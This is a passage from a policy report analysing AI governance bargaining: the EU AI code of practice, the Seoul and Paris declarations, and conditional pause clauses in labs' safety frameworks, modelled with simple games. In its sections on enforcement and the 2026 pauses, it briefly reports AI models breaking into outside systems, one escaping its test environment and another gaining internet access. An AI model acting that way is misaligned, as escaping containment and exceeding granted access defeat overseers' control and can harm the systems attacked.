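| Transparency | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Copyright | −6 | 3 | 3 |
| Safety and security | 4 | −2 | 6 |
| All three | −3 | 2 | 11 |

If the regulator offers only the whole code, X refuses and Y signs, which gives the regulator 11. If labs can choose chapters, X signs the safety chapter and Y signs the other two, and the regulator again gets 11. Which offer is better for the regulator depends on which type of lab is more common. With two labs like X and one like Y, the regulator gets 17 from free choice and 11 from the whole package. With one like X and two like Y, it gets 16 from free choice and 22 from the whole package.

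The regulator would do best to let X sign one chapter while holding Y to all three. But Y would then ask for the same exception, since dropping the safety chapter would raise its total from 2 to 4. In practice, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI all signed the whole code, so an exception for xAI has not yet led to widespread partial signing. They may have valued every chapter, or feared what regulators and customers would think of a partial signature.

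Letting labs choose which chapters to sign also undermines trades between chapters. If labs win softer safety terms by accepting stricter copyright terms, a lab that signs only the safety chapter gets the softer terms without accepting the stricter ones. Drafters who foresee this have less reason to offer the concession. No public record shows that the drafters of the EU code made such a trade, and they wrote the three chapters separately, which would have made a trade harder to arrange.

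The Act limits the damage, because xAI still has to obey copyright law. The European Commission (2026) told the European Parliament that signatories have promised to use web crawlers that respect robots.txt, a file website owners can use to tell crawlers to stay away. The Commission is also preparing a list of other ways for authors to opt out of AI training. It expects all providers, including those that haven't signed, to respect them, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. The more the Commission applies the same terms to everyone, the less a lab gains by declining a chapter. Unbundling would do more harm to a purely voluntary package, because declining a chapter would remove the obligation altogether.

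### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, commission independent evaluations and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions and will use formal powers if those are not enough.

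The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) states that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. The law did not delay the start of enforcement for general-purpose models, although models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A lab that had refused to sign the code in the hope of a general delay would have misjudged its alternative to signing.

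The strength of that alternative also depends on the Commission's willingness and ability to act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that the AI Office had 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission wanted 38 more staff. President Trump had threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price" after it fined Google under a different law. If labs think such pressure will deter the Commission, they will expect less harm from refusing.

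The Commission first used its new powers on 24 August. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission had sent questions to more than 30 unnamed companies. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) adds that the companies were in the United States, Europe and Asia. The requests followed incidents in which AI models broke into outside systems, including an attack by OpenAI's models on the developer platform Hugging Face.

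The European Commission asked some AI developers how they protect against model theft, give external evaluators access and monitor models after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission did not send these safety questions to some leading developers because it had already been in close contact with them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). The Commission also contacted companies about copyright if they had not published the required summary of training data or had not answered informal requests.

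These criteria concern what companies did, not whether they signed. Signing may still have helped, since most providers of the most advanced models are signatories and the AI Office had been holding technical discussions with providers since 2025. Without the list of recipients, outsiders cannot compare signatories with similar companies that refused. Signatories can still face questions. In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, for more details about their incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

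The AI Office's requests for information reveal something about the alternative to signing the code. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, infers that the AI Office expects companies either to have signed the code or to have complied with its three chapters another way. If so, even companies that don't sign are measured against the code. A company that refuses must bear most of the code's costs and also explain why its own methods are equivalent. It remains free to choose those methods and to argue in court that a term of the code goes beyond the Act.

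*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for AI models in the German public sector, scored the public documentation of 39 models, 18 of them from signatories, and found little difference between the two groups. Signatories' models averaged 27.6 and the others 26.3. Nearly all of the difference came from documents about permitted uses, and signatories were no more open about training data or computing costs. This doesn't show that signing had no effect, because the signatories were mostly companies selling access to their models, while many of the others were research labs and developers of open models. Much of the documentation the code requires is also meant for regulators and business customers, so a lab could comply without telling the public more.

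### Unused joint gains

The text probably left some joint gains unused, most plausibly where it is vague. Labs and evaluators might both prefer a clear standard for adequate access, because they would spend less time negotiating. But a lab that benefits from giving little access would lose from a clear standard, so the standard would be a joint gain only if it came in a package that compensated the lab, for example with faster review of its reports.

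The safety chapter's Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, is a stronger candidate. In October 2026, more than a year after most labs signed, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offered a legal interpretation and a detailed checklist. If the code had included such guidance, labs would have known what to do earlier. But the drafters were already late, and a few more months of work might have harmed everyone more than the uncertainty did.

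Verification may offer a larger gain. In the open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups and other supporters note that the most demanding duties rely on labs' own declarations, and they call for the EU to check claims about computing use and test results. A lab that already keeps its promises could accept such checks in return for less paperwork, giving the Commission better evidence, while a lab that exaggerates its compliance would refuse.

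The signatories and the AI Office can now look for such improvements in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The taskforce could follow Raiffa's proposal that parties look for a better deal after signing one, with the current code as the fallback. If its members unanimously adopted a change that was already feasible in July 2025, rather than one made possible by later technology or incidents, that would be good evidence that the drafters missed a joint gain. A researcher would also need to ask rightsholders and safety groups, who took part in the drafting, whether the change hurt them, because a change that suits every signatory may come at their expense.

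## International declarations from Seoul in 2024 to Paris in 2026

A lab that refuses the EU's code still has to obey the AI Act. Governments have also asked labs to join international declarations that have no law behind them, so a lab that refuses loses little except goodwill. The two most important declarations are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 and the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026.

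### The Seoul commitments

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, as well as the Chinese developers Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. A company that could not stay below them promised not to develop or deploy the model. This contingent term is severe on paper, but each company chooses its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them.

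In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks. All twelve had signed at Seoul. The other eight signatories, including Mistral, Samsung and the three Chinese developers, were not on the list. xAI had only a draft by the deadline and did not publish a final version until August 2025.

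The French non-profit SaferAI audited the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Hardly any company had stated the capability level at which it would pause development, though this was a central part of what they had promised.

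In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the commitments because it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March but did not publish safety information until weeks later. Google said it was keeping its promises. The commitments require transparency but set no deadline, so both positions were arguable.

Companies therefore did better on the promise that anyone could check, publishing a document, than on the one that might have stopped a product.

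### What the Paris Call promises

President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. About 50 people took part, many by video. The table covers the Call's three commitments, using the full text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). "Duty" here means a promise in plain terms, although no court would enforce it.

| Commitment | Promise | Who makes it | Strength |
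|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluation | Set up a common framework for evaluation and risk management | Everyone | Duty |
| 1. Evaluation | Support it with common standards and tools | Everyone | Intention ("would be supported") |
| 1. Evaluation | Publish evaluation findings and create a shared repository | Everyone | Qualified duty ("non-sensitive findings") |
| 2. Responsibility | Comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Everyone | Duty |
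| 2. Responsibility | Clarify who is liable for large-scale damage | Governments | Intention ("recognize the need") |
| 2. Responsibility | Disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | Labs | Duty |
| 2. Responsibility | Support independent evaluation | Labs | Qualified duty ("where appropriate and proportionate to the risk") |
| 2. Responsibility | Build mechanisms to shut down models within their control | Labs | Duty |
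| 2. Responsibility | Address the removal of safeguards from models | Labs | Intention ("acknowledge the risk") |
| 2. Responsibility | Create clear governance with independent oversight | Labs | Intention ("working on") |
| 3. Warning | Share information and report incidents | Everyone | Duty |
| 3. Warning | Create a cooperation mechanism for incidents | Everyone | Intention to explore ("exploring whether") |
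| 3. Warning | Offer whistleblowers confidential channels | Governments | Duty |

Six of the thirteen promises are duties, but none has a deadline. The duty to comply with national standards requires little of companies in countries that have no standards, and companies elsewhere usually have to comply anyway. The promise on independent evaluation has a second qualification, "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a lab could keep the promise by carrying on as before.

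The shutdown promise is the most substantial. It covers training and internal use as well as public release, and an outsider could in principle ask for a demonstration. But the text doesn't state when a lab must use the mechanism. The Seoul commitments did state when a lab should stop, but they let each lab define the trigger.

The official texts differ by one word. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as the areas needing urgent results. The Dutch version and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". The word appears only in the preamble, and none of the three commitments specifies how one party would check another.

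### Who signed and who stayed out

The Canadian list has six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Sakana AI, Synthesia and Domyn). Press reports used these figures. The Dutch list, published on 10 November, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and omits Sakana AI.

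According to the Canadian page, the declaration was open to new endorsements and its organisers were updating it, so the Dutch list is probably more reliable. No source contradicts that list on Britain or Sierra Leone. Japan's signature is less certain. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, wrote a day later that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi had not signed, though he may have relied on the first list. The news agency Jiji Press, in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026), reported that she spoke by video but did not mention a signature. The best-supported count is eight countries and nine companies, with Japan and Sakana AI in doubt.

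*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (Nichols, 2026) also notes that they did not sign but reports no reasons from any of them.

China signed the statement from the Paris summit of February 2025, but the United States refused, reportedly because of its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment (CSIS, *France’s AI Action Summit*). The Paris Call drops most of those themes but is still multilateral. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to model weights and training processes, and that the United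 States has no reason to bind its companies through an international agreement when it can regulate them at home. The explanation for the United States fits the Paris Call better than the one for China, because the text would not have forced China to open its labs to anyone.

Google evidently doesn't object to declarations in general. It signed the Seoul commitments and the EU's code, and in December 2026 it joined Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in signing the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development that followed a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). It may have objected to the Paris text itself, or it may have wanted to avoid signing something that its own government had not. Meta signed at Seoul but refused the EU's code, so its absence from Paris fits a more sceptical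 recent record.

The French AI safety centre CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth, as Stanciuc reports. CeSIA is right about the wording, which sets no common limits on risk. Macron defended the result in a post that day, writing that the meeting had obtained commitments "from all" on independent evaluation, sharing alerts and making developers accountable. He overstated the agreement, since at least one government took part but did not sign. In their own text, the signatories make the more modest claim that the declaration lays foundations and speeds up work already under way.

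### Why many signatures weaken a text

Suppose each party has a strongest version of the terms that it would accept, on a scale from 0 to 10, and that these limits are scattered evenly and at random. A text that everyone must sign can be no stronger than the lowest limit. With n parties, the expected value of that lowest limit is

10 / (n + 1).

If parties' limits were random, one party would on average accept a strength of 5, four parties would all accept 2, and eighteen parties, the number of names on the Dutch list, would all accept about 0.5. Real limits aren't random, because governments that dislike regulation may not attend and hosts can leave out a party that asks for too much. But a host who measures success by the number of signatures has a reason to keep weakening the text.

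Drafting can also produce a text weaker than anybody wanted. Suppose all eighteen parties would sign a strong draft, but each asks for one qualification, such as "where appropriate", on the clause that worries it most. Each qualification benefits the party that requests it by 2 and harms every other party by 0.2. Nobody would walk out over a loss of 0.2, so the drafters accept them all. Each party then gains 2 from its own request and loses 17 × 0.2 = 3.4 from the others', which leaves it 1.4 worse off than under the strong draft. Every party would gain if all the qualifications were removed together, but none would give up its own first.

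In the worked example, L, F and R could end up with a declaration with no terms even though all three preferred other packages. The governments' summit statements came close to this outcome. The February 2025 statement drew more signatories than the 29 that CSIS counts at Bletchley Park in 2023 or the 11 it counts for the governments' declaration at Seoul. Its only reference to safety promises by labs, in the text carried by CNW (2025), is "we note the voluntary commitments launched there".

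Weakening a text can also lose signatures. Britain refused to sign the 2025 statement because, a government spokesperson said, it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security. A party that wants strong terms may gain almost nothing from a weak text, and signing one could make that party look satisfied. Under the lowest-limit model, every party accepts anything weaker than its maximum, so the model excludes such refusals.

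### Depth and participation

The economist Scott Barrett studied the same problem in environmental treaties, which no world government enforces. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he found that such a treaty can keep many members only when it achieves little more than they would have done without it. The deeper the cuts, the more a country gains by leaving and benefiting from the others' cuts without making its own.

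A simple version of the argument shows how quickly this temptation grows. Suppose every unit of restraint by any state is worth 1 to each state, including itself, and that restraint of depth d costs the state d²/2. A state acting alone chooses a depth of 1, because any more would cost it more than it gains. Now suppose a treaty asks for depth d. A state that leaves while the others stay saves (d² − 1)/2 in costs and loses d − 1 in benefits, so its net gain from leaving is

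(d² − 1)/2 − (d − 1) = (d − 1)²/2.

A state's gain from leaving the treaty is 0 at depth 1, 0.5 at depth 2, 2 at depth 3 and 40.5 at depth 10. Depth 10 would be best for ten states as a group, giving each 100 − 50 = 50. But if the only deterrent to leaving is embarrassment equivalent to a loss of 2, the treaty can go no deeper than 3, and each state gets 30 − 4.5 = 25.5. That is still much better than the 9.5 each would get with no treaty.

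Barrett's *Consensus Treaties* (2002) compares shallow agreements that everyone joins with deep ones that only a few join, and finds that either can achieve more. For example, three states at depth 3 and seven acting alone at depth 1 produce 16 units of restraint. If all ten joined one agreement, they would produce 20 units at depth 2 but only 15 at depth 1.5.

The calculation treats every state's restraint as equally valuable, which is wrong for frontier AI. Most of the danger that the Paris Call describes comes from a few companies, so a signature from Google would matter more than several from governments without a frontier lab. A narrow deal among the leading developers and their home governments could do more than a global declaration, but it would also need the parties that stayed out of Paris.

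### Making it costly to stay out

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, came to have both demanding commitments and universal membership. It took effect only after at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no early member had to act alone. It also required members to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later to stop selling the chemicals to them and importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Non-members that could show they met the same limits were exempt.

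Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these restrictions changed the choice for countries outside. Suppose a country does a share s of its relevant trade with members, and that this trade is worth T in total. If it stays out, it loses sT. If it joins, it loses its trade with the remaining non-members, worth (1 − s)T. Using the earlier formula for the temptation to leave, it should join when

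(2s − 1)T ≥ (d − 1)²/2.

With T = 10 and a depth of 3, countries do better by joining once s reaches 60%. Below that point the restrictions help keep countries out, and above it each new member makes refusing worse for the rest. This is why the protocol's two-thirds condition mattered so much.

Trade restrictions were one of several causes of success. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and the United States had good reasons to cut its own use whatever others did. In 1990, members agreed to create a fund for developing countries' extra costs, and China and India joined in 1991 and 1992. Because the threat of trade restrictions, the fund and the substitutes arrived at around the same time, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

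A coalition on AI could restrict several things:

- **Customers.** Members could bar models whose developers had not met the agreement's terms. The EU already makes access to its market depend on obeying the AI Act, wherever the developer is based.
- **Chips.** The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and Japan makes other essential equipment. Withholding these would hurt any country with frontier labs.
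- **Information and approvals.** Members could accept each other's test results, so that a lab would need only one evaluation to enter all their markets.

The first two would both be weak in a coalition without the United States, where s would be low because most frontier labs and the largest AI chip designers are American. If the Paris signatories banned non-members' models, they would lose access to Google's products, while Google would lose only part of its market. The United States would probably retaliate, and ASML's machines also depend on American components. Sharing test results would be an easier start because it rewards members without punishing anyone. Warnings about dangerous incidents make a poor reward, since withholding them from an outsider could let an incident spread to members.

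Enforcement would be harder too, because an AI model trained without the agreed precautions may show no trace of how the lab made it. The Montreal Protocol's members faced the same difficulty with some products. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for a banned chemical, but in 1993 the members decided that they could not feasibly restrict products made with the chemicals but no longer containing them.

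### Did the first steps lead anywhere?

Defenders of weak declarations often call them first steps. The ozone negotiations support this view, because the Vienna Convention of 1985 required research and cooperation but no cuts, and the Montreal Protocol followed it. Wilkinson and colleagues are more doubtful about AI and warn that non-binding codes risk "documenting this reality, instead of shaping it".

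At least one term agreed in Seoul has become law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. New York will require the same from January 2027, as The Paypers reports in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California's legislators noted that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily but that their reporting was too inconsistent to rely on, which gave legislators a reason to make the existing practice compulsory.

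The Seoul summit was only partly responsible for the companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, and the European Parliament had approved the AI Act, which includes a duty to assess and reduce systemic risks, two months before the companies signed. The strongest evidence that the summit had an effect is that several companies, including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, published their first frameworks in the days before the February 2025 deadline.

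The promise to stop, which is harder for labs to keep, has changed much less and is still largely voluntary. SB 53 requires developers to describe their thresholds and follow their own frameworks, but it doesn't set a level of risk at which development must end. The EU's code likewise leaves most of the thresholds to the labs.

This gives some reason to expect that Paris Call terms on disclosure and incident reporting will appear in more national laws, especially since several countries and states already have such rules. The declaration itself does little to help, because it sets no review date and requires no progress reports. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, required its members to reassess their controls at least every four years.

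### Britain's plan and the United Nations' deadline

In 2027, Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda, according to 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026). On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The UK Prime Minister's Office published the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026).

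The G20 normally works by consensus, so every member would be a required party. President Trump had already rejected Burnham's push for global rules in September, according to *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026). Britain would then have to choose between a text weak enough for the United States to accept and a stronger one without US support. The second is possible, since the other members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg in 2025 while the United States boycotted the summit. The G20 also deals with trade and finance, so Britain could look for a package in which a reluctant country gains on another issue.

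Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, as Business Quarter reports in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). That order weakens Britain's alternative to a deal, because with its own law already in place it could more easily refuse a poor compact. But by waiting, Britain could match its rules to whatever the G20 agrees, so companies would not have to meet two standards.

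On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote, so no single country could block one, but it would not bind members. A treaty would bind only the states that ratified it. The Law of the Sea conference took nine years to write its treaty, so a one-year deadline favours something closer to the Paris Call.

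Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that governments draft treaty texts in advance, including agreed "red lines", so that countries can adopt them quickly once an AI crisis makes them willing to accept more. In negotiation terms, a crisis would make having no deal look worse and so bring stronger terms into the ZOPA. By November 2026, AI agents had already attempted to hack businesses and governments, as Nichols notes, but the United States and China did not sign even the mild terms on offer in Paris.

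## Safety promises by labs that depend on what rivals do

Labs also make safety promises on their own, without a summit or a regulator. The most important are in their safety frameworks, which a lab can rewrite at any time without anyone else's agreement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published versions that make some of their restraint depend on what competitors do.

### The clauses

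Anthropic's framework has changed the most. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (September 2023) to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without such safeguards. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

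The company gives its reasoning in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. If one lab paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic therefore separates the precautions it will take whatever others do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. An appendix contains three promises that depend on competitors:

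| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has "strong evidence" that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does |
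| A competitor has a much better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The first two promises apply only to highly capable models. These are, roughly, models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress.

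Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, where the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but it doesn't promise to.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Anthropic employee who led the policy's rewrite argued that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The post also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Earlier versions did contain this exception, but the default changed in February 2026. Anthropic previously needed a reason not to pause when its safeguards fell short, whereas it now has no duty to delay without evidence about its rivals.

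In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The first version of the framework, from December 2023, had no such clause. In November 2026 OpenAI published a new framework for managing a model's safety throughout its life, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026).

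Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 has a looser condition. The company wrote that its adoption of the precautions might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, since the precautions protect society only if all relevant developers take them.

### The incentive to pause

A simple game with two labs shows why a lab might want such a clause. Each lab chooses to pause or race. If both pause they get 4 each, and if both race they get 2 each. A lab that pauses alone gets 0, while its rival gets t.

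| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets t |
| **A races** | A gets t, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Let p be the probability that A assigns to B pausing. Pausing is then worth 4p to A, and racing is worth tp + 2(1 − p). A should pause when

4p ≥ tp + 2(1 − p).

If t is 3, this gives p ≥ 2/3, so A should pause if it thinks B is at least two-thirds likely to pause. If t is 5, p would have to be at least 2, which is impossible for a probability, so A should race whatever it believes about B.

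A joint pause is in the ZOPA whether t is 3 or 5, because both labs prefer 4 to the 2 they would get without a deal. But t affects whether they keep the agreement. When t is 3, a lab loses 1 by breaking it, so each lab only needs to be confident that its rival will comply. When t is 5, a lab gains 1 by breaking it, so that confidence makes cheating more attractive. Game theorists call the first case a stag hunt and the second a prisoner's dilemma.

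Lab leaders who offer to slow down if others do implicitly set t at 3 for themselves. Mills (2026) reported in *Slowing AI Development Backed by OpenAI After 2026 Breach* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was open to slowing down voluntarily alongside other labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that coordination would let labs take time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no lab could slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

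The labs' critics tend to assume that t is 5 and that each lab wants its rivals to stop so that it can win. One commenter quoted by InfoQ accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting to become federally protected monopolies before they had to compete with Google, open-source developers or China.

Anthropic's policy combines the two assumptions. Its promise to match careful competitors implies that it would not exploit their restraint, so its own t is below 4. But it gave up the unconditional pause because others would race ahead, which implies that at least some of them have a t above 4. The old promise would have worked well against a rival with a t of 3. If that rival had believed that Anthropic would pause whatever happened, it would have got 4 by pausing and only 3 by racing. A rival with a t of 5 would have raced, leaving Anthropic with 0.

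A law can give A a reason to pause even when t is 5. Suppose it imposes a penalty k on any lab that races. A should then pause when p ≥ 2 − k. A penalty of 1.5 lowers the required probability to 50%, and with a penalty of 2, A should pause whatever it expects B to do.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI nevertheless slowed down three times in 2026 without waiting for anyone:

- On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by reward), as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). An unreleased model had escaped its test environment, and OpenAI also moved resources to safety work, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.
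- From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI described this pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).
- In late September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), quotes its safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

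OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The game above gives a lab that pauses alone the worst possible payoff, 0, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI paused. The most likely explanation is that 0 is too low for a pause of a week or two, especially just after an accident, when carrying on could lead to another break-out and a harsher response from governments and customers.

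Let s be the value of pausing alone. With t at 3, the required probability becomes

p ≥ (2 − s) / (3 − s),

which is 2/3 when s is 0, 1/2 when s is 1, and 0 when s is 2. A lab may therefore make a short pause alone and still refuse a long one unless its rivals join. OpenAI's pauses show that it would accept a delay of about two weeks by itself, and that it would give up a planned release. They are poor evidence of what it would do if safety required six months. Its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

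No public record shows a rival matching either pause while it lasted. Anthropic came closest to responding. In his September essay, Amodei urged every frontier lab to act as if the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models "had happened to them". He promised outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's, but did not announce a pause.

On 30 November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was at least six weeks and that Amodei attributed it to the company's own safety standards rather than to any incident. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* that Anthropic also planned to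 move more than 100 additional engineers to safety work.

Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on AI. Deutscher reports that OpenAI had taken "a similar step" with its next flagship model, but Constantin's account of the same post mentions only the September pause. Both labs had seen the same incidents, which would have given each a reason to slow down whatever the other did, so we shouldn't conclude that they were now pausing in response to each other.

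Google seems to have carried on. InfoQ quotes a user who hoped Google would crush both labs and who praised its Neon model from the week before. Comments like this are weak evidence about the market, but they illustrate a cautious lab's fear that customers will try a rival's product and stay with it.

Amodei's proposals are also rare evidence of how much more a lab would accept if its rivals were bound too. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. The wait should slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human involvement. InfoQ reports that Amodei wants a law requiring every lab to wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. The comparison is rough, because Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment, and people who ask for a law often ask for more than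 they expect to get.

### A promise that starts when others sign

Labs could make their promises conditional on what rivals promise. Lab A might publish a commitment to pause at a certain level of danger that takes effect when labs B and C make the same commitment. This contingent term removes the risk of pausing alone. In the two-lab game, A gets 4 if B signs and keeps the agreement. If B refuses, A's promise never takes effect and A gets 2, the same as if A had not signed. A therefore loses nothing by signing, however unlikely it thinks B is to follow, and the two-thirds requirement no longer applies.

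Suppose each lab gets 4 if both keep the agreement, and t if it races in secret while the other keeps it. When t is 3, both labs would keep the agreement. When t is 5, each would gain by racing in secret, so they also need a referee. If the referee discovers a breach early with probability d, after which both labs race and get 2 each, cheating has an expected payoff of 5(1 − d) + 2d. This is no more than 4 when d is at least 1/3.

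OpenAI's 2025 clause only permits it to relax its safeguards, so a careless rival could cause OpenAI to lower them, but a careful rival could not oblige it to raise them. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors can require it to raise its safeguards. However, Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies.

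The word "all" in Anthropic's clause makes the condition even harder to meet. If four competitors each independently have a 90% chance of having strong safety measures, the chance that all four do is 66%. If every lab adopted the same clause, each could also wait indefinitely for the others to go first. Setting a signing date when all the promises begin solves that problem.

Jonas Schuett and Jide Alaga proposed a scheme of this kind in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Labs would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause certain work and notify the other labs, which would pause related work until adequate precautions were in place. They described four versions. The weakest relied on public pressure, and the second on an agreement among the labs. In the third, one auditor would test every lab's models, and in the fourth, the law would require the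 tests and pauses.

Under the scheme, a lab loses less by admitting a failed test, since its rivals stop too. The scheme also gives a lab that has fallen behind a reason to welcome or even exaggerate a failure, because any one failure holds up the leaders.

OpenAI's pauses came closest to the weakest version, except that its rivals didn't stop, while Amodei's legislative proposals come closest to the strongest. AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The signatories included Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, which adds that the White House was considering making the terms binding. The accord could help with verification, but neither account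 mentions a promise to pause when a rival does.

A promise that labs could actually sign would have to settle three things.

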